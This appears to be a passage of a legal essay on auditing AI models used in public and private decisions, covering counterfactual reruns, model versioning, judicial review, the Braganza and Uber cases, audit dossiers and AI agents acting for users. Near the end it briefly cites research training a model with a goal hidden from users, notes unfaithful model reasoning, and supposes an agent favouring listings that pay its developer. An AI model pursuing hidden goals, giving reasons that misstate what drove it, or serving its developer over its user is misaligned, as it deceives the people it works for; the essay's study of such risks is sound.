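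Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The table for the Hardship Payments Act has 12 factors, which make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. The auditor can start with pairs that have an obvious connection, such as a surname and a postcode, or an earlier refusal and a complaint about the council. The auditor may also find other pairs to test in the model's written reasoning, but cannot use that reasoning to rule any out.

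Deleting one fact at a time can miss the influence of facts that are each enough to produce the same decision. If either poor spelling or the earlier refusal would be enough to make the model refuse Dana, it will still refuse when only one is deleted, and each will appear to have no influence. The auditor should therefore also delete both together, as with the two improper aims in the humanities-grant case.

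### Models that have changed since the decision

A rerun tests the version of the model that the auditor runs. If the vendor updated its model in February, a test in March provides little evidence about the recommendation that Dana received in January. The new version may have lost a bias that the old version had, or acquired a different one. A council that wants to be able to answer a claim should therefore require its vendor to keep old versions available at least until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

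If a vendor will not agree, the council could run the test when it makes the decision. For each refusal, it could automatically run the file again without any prohibited facts and save both results. This would catch some errors before they reached the applicant, and a later court would not have to reconstruct anything. The test would work only for facts that the council had listed.

### The same outcome for a bad reason

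An unchanged outcome does not show that the model reasoned lawfully. The model might refuse Dana because of her earlier application and, once the auditor removes that fact, refuse her because of her spelling. Both refusals would rest on a prohibited consideration. Unchanged verdicts were similarly ambiguous in the study that swapped one legal authority for another.

A fact can also influence the model without changing its final recommendation. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability of answering yes falls from 95% to 85%. The most likely answer is still yes, so counting changed answers misses the shift. A similar shift may change the recommendation for another applicant whose case is closer to the threshold. Some vendors let customers see these probabilities, and where they don't, repeated runs can estimate them.

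Under section 31(2A), an English court will often refuse a remedy for an error that did not change the outcome. An auditor has reason to pursue even these errors. If the model penalises earlier applications but would have refused Dana anyway, her claim may fail. The council is still running a model that breaches section 3 and will eventually refuse someone who should have been paid.

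## What courts can check and what auditors can check

An auditor with access to the council's model can run Dana's file through it as often as needed. Her lawyer would normally have no right to test the model and would have to argue from witness statements. A judge will therefore see test results only if the council ran the tests or let somebody else run them.

### Why technical evidence seldom reaches a judge

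English judicial review suits cases where both sides agree what an official did and argue about whether the law allowed it. Whether a model penalises earlier applications is a disputed fact, and a claimant has few ways to prove it. Judges rarely order disclosure, so the claimant depends on the authority's duty of candour, which the authority may breach. *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* (Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens) describes a case about child asylum seekers in France whom the Home Office had refused to bring to Britain. The government left out evidence that would have corrected the trial judge on three important points. The Court of Appeal called this a serious breach, though not necessarily one in bad faith.

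Judges also admit expert evidence only when they need it. In the case about solicitors' fees, the court accepted that an expert may help where the alleged flaw is a serious technical error. Sales expects many challenges to automated decisions to qualify. He adds that judges may have to let each side cross-examine the other's experts, which would be slow and expensive. Alshehri's *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (2025) identifies a lack of expertise as one of the main obstacles for the courts, tribunals and ombudsmen who review these decisions.

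The three-month time limit makes all this harder, and Sales thinks judges should extend it more readily for automated decisions. He also notes that the court has no formal process for examining all the claims from one algorithm together, and suggests pilot cases or group litigation.

The picture is less bleak where the authority holds a simple tool. Tomlinson and colleagues describe three cases in which English judges insisted on openness:

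- In *Savva* (2010), a council had to publish and explain the formula it used to set personal care budgets.
- In *Ames* (2018), the Legal Aid Agency could not lawfully withhold the calculator behind its offer of a barrister's fee.
- In *Eisai* (2008), the body that assesses medicines for the health service had to give a drug company a fully executable version of its cost model.

*Eisai* is the most useful precedent for language models. Dana would learn little from a vendor's source code, but with the council's prompt and a working copy of the model, her expert could change one fact and see whether the output changed.

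Judges may also accept evidence from invented cases. In *UNISON*, a challenge to fees for employment tribunals, the first court wanted evidence from real people who could not afford to pay. The higher courts accepted that well-constructed hypothetical claimants could help prove that the fees were unaffordable, and the Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017. An expert who ran invented hardship files through a model could cite that ruling, although it is easier to show how a fee affects a household budget than how a model behaves.

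### The Houston teachers and the secret score

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated teachers partly by a statistical score that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. For example, if a teacher's pupils fell 3 points short and the standard error was 1.2, the score was −2.5. Any score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest band. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

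SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or even to the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores or paid anyone else to. It also conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score. The teachers' own expert tried and failed, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. When somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct the score.

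Under the US Constitution, a public school teacher facing dismissal is entitled to reasons detailed enough for the teacher to show any error in them. The judge found that the evidence "amply" supported the claim that Houston had denied its teachers such reasons, and let the claim go ahead. The district won part of its motion, and the ruling came before trial, so it did not finally decide the case.

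The judge distinguished whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from whether the score measured good teaching. Secrecy prevented the teachers from checking even the calculation, which is a matter of arithmetic and data entry.

Courts have ways to protect trade secrets while letting a claimant's experts see them. Sales suggests confidentiality rings, which limit who may read the material, and Caputo suggests the American equivalent, a protective order. Neither would have been enough in Houston without an order against SAS, because the district did not have the code. The district, like the police force in *Bridges*, should have secured access before signing the contract.

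### Who has to prove what

When nobody can establish the facts, the party with the burden of proof loses. In judicial review that is normally the claimant, so an authority is less likely to lose when less is known about its system, and it could even improve its chances by buying software that it cannot explain.

Sales asks whether a claimant will have to prove that the whole system is flawed, since every decision rests on the same central logic. Tomlinson and colleagues raised the question earlier and thought this requirement would give government "another strong shield". The answer should depend on what the claimant wants. If Dana asks the court to quash her own refusal, she should need to prove only an error in that decision. If she wants the council to stop using the model, she should have to show that the problem affects many other files. In Robodebt, the same proof served both purposes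 because the flaw was a single written rule. A language model that misreads savings in 3% of files is flawed, but most of its decisions do not contain that error.

English law already makes challenges to whole systems difficult. In *Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a claimant who calls a system unfair must show that the unfairness is inherent in the system across the full run of cases. In the *A* case (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether officials can operate a policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that they will deal unlawfully with "a material and identifiable number of cases". The judges did not want courts to decide statistically how much risk of unfairness is too much. Dana's council could argue that its policy is lawful because officers can check every figure the model gives them. A court might well agree, even if few officers check the figures.

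Sales suggests two other ways to help claimants, besides making the authority explain a system that shows signs of a wider problem. Judges could adjust the standard of review according to how opaque the system is. A claimant could also rely on the duty to inquire, which is the most practical route because it needs no new rule. But an authority that inquired properly and still missed a bias has a good defence.

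Requiring the authority to explain is fair because the authority chose the system and can test it at far lower cost than an applicant can. In an earlier lecture, Sales also proposed an expert "algorithm commission" to which judges could refer code for a neutral assessment. The commission would supply the statistical skill that the judges in *A* said courts lack, but judges could use it only after somebody had sued.

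### Caputo's dossier, trigger and deference

Caputo wants agencies to do the technical work before anybody sues, and wants American courts to check that they did it. His first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would add to the administrative record whenever it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would cover:

- what the system does, how much discretion the human reviewer has, and whether reviewers use it;
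- where the training data and the operating data come from, including known gaps;
- how well the system performs, with separate results for different groups and types of case;
- what attempts to make it fail have revealed, and what the agency did about them;
- how the agency will notice if performance declines, and what result triggers a review;
- what explanations the system can give, and their known limitations;
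- every change to the system, and the reason for it;
- which officials own it and can authorise changes;
- what the vendor's contract allows the agency to inspect, and what it keeps secret.

The dossier would need more detail when the stakes are higher, so software that sorts the post would need very little. Claimants could challenge an agency over gaps in its dossier. Houston's school district would have had trouble completing the entries on performance and vendor access.

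The second proposal is the material-model-change trigger. An agency that rewrites a rule must normally tell the public and invite comments, but it can replace the model that applies the rule without telling anyone. Caputo would require an updated dossier, public notice and an account of the expected impact whenever a model update is material. To decide whether an update is material, officials would look at whether it changes the approval rate, the factors that drive the outputs, the results for particular groups, or the model's basic design.

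Two versions of a model can have the same approval rate but make different recommendations for many applicants. Suppose Dana's council runs 1,000 saved files through the old and new versions of its model, and each version recommends payment in 600. If 70 applicants moved from payment to refusal and another 70 moved the other way, the update changed the recommendation for 140 people. The council should compare the results file by file, and also rerun the old version to see how many answers change by chance. To detect a change in the factors the model relies on, Caputo suggests checking whether the network's internal activity differs on a fixed set of cases. Repeating the tests for prohibited and mandatory factors would be more informative, because retraining can alter that activity without altering those factors.

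The US Supreme Court held in *Perez v Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that judges may not invent procedures that Congress did not require. Caputo answers that an agency whose new model applies a different standard has in effect amended its rule, so the existing procedure for amendments applies. This argument is persuasive if the new model starts refusing everyone who has no letter from an employer, but less so if the 140 changes follow no pattern that could be written as a rule.

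Under the third proposal, deference to audit, a court would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the audit standard. A court would be more sceptical of an agency that had skipped this work. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed, but not just by saying that AI is untrustworthy.

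A more familiar approach is for the agency to translate the system's output into ordinary reasons, which the court then reviews. Caputo rejects this because it invites explanations that do not reflect what drove the decision. A judge who accepts one has verified only that the agency "can tell a good story". The experiments in which models named the right law without depending on it support his objection. He still wants applicants to receive plain explanations, checked against the file and the system's behaviour in similar cases. Dana needs reasons in order to object, even if a court should not treat them as proof of how the model works.

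### Records of a process and records of a decision

The framework that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021 covers much of the same ground from a different starting point. They divide automated decision-making into four stages and twelve steps:

| Stage | Steps that need records |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, defining the problem, impact assessment |
| Building the model | Collecting data, preparing it, training, testing |
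| Making decisions | Deployment, use, consequences |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

Caputo's dossier has fixed contents, is meant for courts, and carries a legal reward for completing it. Cobbe and colleagues leave the contents open because a regulator, a judge and an applicant need different information. They require the information to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. They also insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice drifts from the manual. A dossier that describes a careful human review would mislead a court if officers had stopped doing the review.

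Keeping every record can bury the important document, and the police may want detailed records about vulnerable people, or the records may leak. Keeping too little is just as damaging. When EU citizens applied to stay in Britain after Brexit, software checked their tax and benefits records for evidence of residence. Tomlinson and colleagues report that the Home Office did not retain the checks, so nobody could later audit how they produced a result.

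Brandes works at the level of the single decision. In his account, a good record has to let a stranger explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. He derives ten questions by asking which of those uses would fail if the record left one answer out. For Dana, the record would have to state:

1. what she claimed;
2. why the answer was not obvious;
3. what material the council considered;
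4. who or what decided;
5. which rule applied, and how;
6. what the result was, and how long it lasts;
7. what the result does not establish, for example that she was dishonest;
8. what has to remain true for it to stand;
9. whether anyone can repeat the decision, and which parts they cannot;
10. where and on what grounds she can challenge it.

A record can meet this standard and still document a wrong decision. Brandes built an example in which a system was supposed to flag changes to a medical trial only if they came after patients began to enrol, but it flagged an earlier change. The record included both the rule and the dates, so a reader who checked the dates against the rule would find the mistake.

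It is harder to ensure that a decision record is true than that it is complete. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi et al., 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about how record-keeping changes organisations. Brandes reports that most of those who had noticed a change thought it was positive, but some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, colleagues altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Brandes recommends comparing a decision record with one that the decision-maker does not control. For Dana's council, that could be the vendor's log of what the model received and returned.

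### What to keep for each ground of review

These frameworks say little about particular legal errors. Dana's council could use the following list to decide what to save.

| Ground | What to save | What someone could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory consideration | The file as the model received it, any summary, and a log of what the officer opened | Whether the eviction notice reached the person deciding |
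| Prohibited consideration | The exact prompt, settings, model version and full output, with a version that still runs | Whether removing the earlier refusal changes the recommendation |
| Improper purpose | Every draft of the instructions, with authors and dates, and the papers behind the purchase | Whether somebody added an aim outside the Act |
| Irrationality | The source of each fact in the output, and the results of any repeated runs | Whether the file supports a savings figure of £14,000 |
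| Duty to inquire | Test results, with the dates on which managers received them | What the council knew about errors when it relied on the model |
| Delegation and fettering | The officer's own notes, departures from the recommendation, and requests for an exception | Whether a person decided and would have listened |
| Inadequate or false reasons | The reasons as they stood at the time, and who adopted them | Whether the letter matches what the officer relied on |

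The council can save most of the items on prohibited considerations automatically. The entries on purpose and delegation depend on people recording their own conduct honestly, so they are the easiest to fake. The same saved file and working model would also work for testing materiality.

### For and against deference to audit

Judges have long experience checking whether agencies followed required procedures, but little experience evaluating neural networks. If courts defer to audits, judges can check the procedure rather than evaluate the network themselves. Audits also cover decisions about people who never sue.

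The cost per decision can be low. If an audit costs £60,000 and the council decides 20,000 applications a year, the audit adds £3 to each. But if the vendor changes the model every month and every change needs a complete new audit, it adds £36. Caputo accepts that his scheme depends on these costs. American agencies already follow burdensome procedures: changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years and involved processing about 700,000 public comments. He argues that audits can be less burdensome because officials can reuse and automate them. He concedes that the proposal fails if audit costs instead rise in step with the complexity of the systems, because the dossier then just adds more paperwork.

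The more serious objection is that a model can pass an audit and still get an individual applicant's case wrong, because the audit measures error rates. Suppose the standard allows a model to misread savings in up to 5% of files, and the council's model does so in 3%. It passes, but about 600 of the 20,000 applicants each year still have the wrong figure in their recommendation. Dana can rebut the presumption easily if the council tells her that the model recorded her savings as £14,000. She will struggle if the model marked her down for a prohibited factor that the auditor never tested, because she has to identify the flaw herself.

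A court could reduce this danger by deferring to an audit only on the questions it answered. A test showing that surnames have no effect deserves weight in a dispute about ethnicity but not in one about spelling. Even if an audit of 200 files finds no problem, Dana should still be able to ask for a test of her own. English judges could do this without a new doctrine by treating a good audit as evidence that the council had met its duty to inquire.

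An audit's value depends on who conducts it and what standard they apply. Caputo proposes audit units inside agencies, outside checks by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and central review of the systems with the greatest effects. He admits that internal auditors may share their colleagues' blind spots. Independence within the executive branch has also become harder to protect. In *Trump v Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ended the rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

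Courts and Congress would keep the final say over what an audit must include, but under Caputo's proposal they could leave the details to an office such as OMB. OMB has also told agencies to speed up their use of AI, which gives it a reason to set a standard they can pass. Agencies have complied unevenly with its existing rules, which is not an encouraging precedent. A standard that covered only accuracy and fairness between groups would miss an improper purpose. The standard would need tests for relevance and purpose before an audit could support a presumption that decisions are lawful.

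Case review and system review also need to be connected. Robodebt's officials corrected each case they lost and continued the scheme. If the law required an authority to send every lost or conceded case to its auditor, the second person to prove the same error could trigger a check of everyone else's file.

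## Decisions by companies and by AI agents

No statute like Dana's Act lists the facts a company must weigh when it refuses a bonus or suspends a driver. For some of these decisions, English courts have relied on the contract instead.

### The missing engineer

Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic on 11 May 2009. Nobody knows how he died. His employment contract entitled his widow to US$230,265 unless "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers" he had died through his own wilful act. BP's investigators listed six points that suggested he had killed himself, including signs of money worries and late record-keeping, and concluded that suicide was the most likely explanation. A BP manager, Sullivan, accepted their report without further inquiry and refused to pay.

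In *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited* (2015), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether BP was entitled to its opinion about how Braganza died, not how he actually died. Lady Hale observed that a party whose decisions affect both sides of a contract has "a clear conflict of interest", which is worse when that party is much more powerful, as employers often are. To prevent abuse, courts read an unwritten term into such contracts, requiring the company to decide rationally, in good faith and consistently with the contract's purpose. Lady Hale included both parts of Lord Greene's *Wednesbury* test in this term, so BP had to consider the right matters and avoid an absurd result.

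BP lost by three votes to two. Its investigators had been trying to improve safety on its ships, whereas Sullivan had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to establish something as unlikely as suicide. Braganza had seemed normal the night before. He was worried about the weather, which gave him a reason to go on deck, and as a Roman Catholic he would have considered suicide a mortal sin. Nobody had asked his widow about the emails that supposedly showed his troubles. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the two dissenters accepted the same legal test but thought BP had enough evidence to meet it.

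A company that relies on software can easily repeat Sullivan's mistake. For example, an employer might buy a tool that predicts which staff will resign, then use the scores to award discretionary bonuses. Like the investigators' report, the scores were produced to answer a different question from the one the employer has to decide.

Mrs Braganza also had two advantages that Dana would lack in judicial review. BP had to prove that its opinion was reasonable, because the clause took away a benefit it would otherwise have owed. BP had conceded that it would pay if it failed, so she received the money and not just a fresh decision. Other claimants may have neither advantage.

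### How far the ruling reaches

Hale thought courts might expect less of most companies than of a modern state. Varuhas (2017), in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law*, traces the difference to why the power was granted. Officials may never use a power for their own benefit, but a bank's power to change an interest rate exists partly to protect the bank. A bank's model can therefore treat the bank's profit as a relevant consideration.

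Later judges have kept the ruling narrow. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on*, a law firm's review of the cases, describes their reception as "lukewarm", at least in commercial disputes. The implied term does not limit an absolute right, such as a bank's right to call in a loan on three months' notice. Judges have also been reluctant to check every factor that a large financial firm considered. In *Macdonald Hotels* (2025), the court held that a lender did not have to balance its interests against the borrower's. But in *Property Alliance Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal said that a bank could not demand a property valuation for a purpose unrelated to its legitimate commercial interests. This resembles the rule against improper purposes, but a company's proper purposes include serving its own interests.

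Wilken (2026), in *A Constraint on or Protection from the Exercise of Contractual Discretions?*, describes a continuing debate on this point between Lord Leggatt and Lord Sales, who also gave the lecture on AI and public law.

### Hiring, credit and platform work

*Braganza* does nothing for a job applicant, who has no contract yet. Discrimination law does protect applicants, but it mainly supplies prohibited considerations. An English employer could probably reject a woman for having red hair, Lord Greene's example of an unlawful reason, unless she could link it to a protected trait such as ethnicity. For private companies, then, an auditor has to assemble the standard from several bodies of law:

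| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A purpose, and often a duty to decide rationally | People with no contract, and absolute rights |
| Discrimination law | A list of prohibited considerations | Bad reasons unconnected with a protected trait |
| Data protection law | Human involvement, information and a way to object | Most questions about whether the reasons were good |

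Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because a bank makes the final choice. Britain, by contrast, generally allows significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on sensitive data, under the same reform that introduced the rights in Article 22C.

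### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

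CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, referred to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out other years and the fraud suspensions. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4% (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

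The authority objected to the lack of human involvement in deactivating drivers, not to the reasons for deactivating them. Among the grounds of review, its finding is closest to unlawful delegation. Uber could have complied by having staff genuinely consider each case, even if they gave weight to something irrelevant. Its systems flagged drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare, but a driver may have been avoiding a closed road. Low ratings may reflect passengers' dislike of an accent. An audit for relevance would examine both problems. Human review would catch the closed road if the reviewer asked the driver, but a reviewer could not detect prejudice from an average rating alone.

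Adams-Prassl (2025), an Oxford law professor, has asked whether a right to a human decision should exist at all. In the Uber case, drivers lost their income before anyone had heard their side, which shows why the right should exist, at least for now. But the right is a poor substitute for checking the reasons behind a decision.

Contract law might not help an English driver much either. Mishcon de Reya's *When will a contractual discretion attract a Braganza duty?* explains that a company with a bare right to terminate a contract can use it for any reason. In the case it discusses, the court declined to apply that rule automatically to a clause that did not end the whole relationship. A driver might therefore have a better contractual argument against a week's suspension than against permanent removal, even though removal does far more harm.

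### Comparing AI agents with government agencies

AI agents make choices as they carry out multi-step tasks. Suppose Dana tells an agent with access to her email to find her a two-bedroom flat for under £900 a month near her son's school. The agent reads 400 listings and shows her three. Many other selections would have satisfied her instruction, so the agent has something like an official's discretion, although no law gave it any power.

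*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American law about government agencies to consider when people who govern AI should give part of that work to AI systems. An AI company might, for instance, have a system propose how capable a model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants to delegate a question of major importance. Judges who cannot assess an agency's science can still check its reasons and evidence, and people whom a rule affects can comment before it takes effect. Caputo would therefore give the AI system a clear aim, require it to give reasons, and perhaps leave final approval to a person who is accountable for the result.

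Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. Extended to agents like Dana's, the argument would be:

1. Agencies and AI agents both exercise power that somebody delegated to them.
2. Both know more about their work than the people who oversee them.
3. Both may pursue ends that their overseers did not choose.
4. Administrative law keeps agencies under control despite these problems.
5. Therefore similar rules can keep AI agents under control.

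The council and the agent both act on delegated power, but the council had power over Dana, whereas the agent acts for her. She now resembles the legislature more than the claimant. The agent may be closer to a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit and whose decisions courts also review, as Varuhas notes. Trustees generally may not profit from their position without permission. By that standard, the agent should not favour listings that pay its developer a commission.

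The claim about knowledge is only partly true. Dana knows better than the agent what sort of home she wants, but she can judge only the three flats it shows her, not the 397 it left out. Similarly, the minister in *Peko-Wallsend* could not judge what his summary left out.

Researchers have trained a model to have a goal that its users could not see, which is good evidence that an agent may pursue ends other than its user's. Caputo attributes the same problem in agencies to outside influence and internal pressures. In an AI agent, it could come from training or from the developer's business interests. An agent can also fail Dana by misunderstanding what she asked for.

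Even if we accept all this, administrative law controls agencies partly through things that AI agents lack, such as a purpose enacted by a legislature. Dana's agent has only one sentence from her, which does not mention her son's asthma. An auditor could infer from her emails that damp matters, much as judges infer relevant factors from an Act, but would have less text and no earlier cases to go on. However, the agent can ask Dana what she meant, which an official cannot do with a past Parliament.

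Unlike a public agency, Dana's agent also has no duty to serve the public, so it can properly put her ahead of everyone else who wants the flat. Other applicants have no right to have it consider their needs. It must still obey the law, and Dana cannot authorise it to forge a payslip because she has no right to forge one herself.

Finally, no established body reviews what agents do. Dana could complain to the developer, or perhaps sue under a contract the developer wrote. Nobody can quash the agent's choice and send it back, and if the agent has signed a lease, she may be stuck with it. Limits set in advance therefore matter more for agents than for agencies. Dana's best protection is a rule requiring the agent to get her approval before it signs anything.

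Caputo hopes that reading a system's chain of thought or internal workings could give people more assurance than they get from human agencies. The experiments on unfaithful reasoning make that doubtful for now, so an auditor would do better to rerun the agent's search with the commissions removed.

### How much written principles leave open

The nearest thing many models have to an enacted purpose is a set of principles written by their developer. Developers often train a model by showing a rater, either a person or another AI system, two possible answers and asking which is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much choice a set of principles leaves to the rater. They took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured, if either. Every pair of answers then fell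 into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, so the principles settle the matter.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other, so the rater has to weigh them.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer, so the rater can choose freely.

The researchers applied this to two public collections of human safety ratings, one from the AI company Anthropic and one known as PKU. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs of answers. When the principles agreed on an answer, human raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's collection and 14% to 20% in PKU's.

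Buyl and colleagues call those choices arbitrary, which is too harsh because the raters were never given the 21 principles. Buyl and colleagues borrowed the principles from a separate project, and Anthropic had largely let its raters follow their own intuitions. GPT-4o may also have misread some principles. When it acted as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't show that it read the principles correctly, because it had defined the consensus itself.

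When principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often each rater favored each one. For example, a rater who chose honesty over helpfulness in 30 of 40 conflicts favored honesty 75% of the time. The researchers used these results to rank the principles for each rater. They then compared two raters' rankings by counting the pairs of principles that the raters put in opposite orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human raters disagreed on 36.6% of pairs in Anthropic's collection and 22.2% in PKU's.

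The researchers also trained two small language models using reward models trained on the human ratings. The reward models ranked the principles much as people did, disagreeing with them on 14% to 21% of pairs. The language models disagreed with people on 44% to 71% of pairs, and were no closer to the human ranking than before this training. All these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that a developer cannot assume its raters' priorities will carry over to the finished model.

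A conflict between principles resembles the situation in *Tesco*, where the law made a factor relevant but left its weight to the minister. But Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop slowly, through decisions that other judges can correct, whereas a model can repeat the same choice across millions of conversations as soon as people start using it.

Dana's agent could face such a conflict on a rental form that asks whether she has a permanent job, because she is still on probation. Helpfulness might favour a plain yes, while honesty would favour mentioning the probation. If the developer has published a rule that honesty comes first, an auditor can give the agent 100 similar forms and count how often it follows the rule. Without a published ranking, the auditor can report which principle the agent usually follows but has little basis for calling the result wrong, unless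 the answer would break the law. Publishing a ranking would give the auditor a standard, but the developer would be setting it for its own product and could change it at any time.
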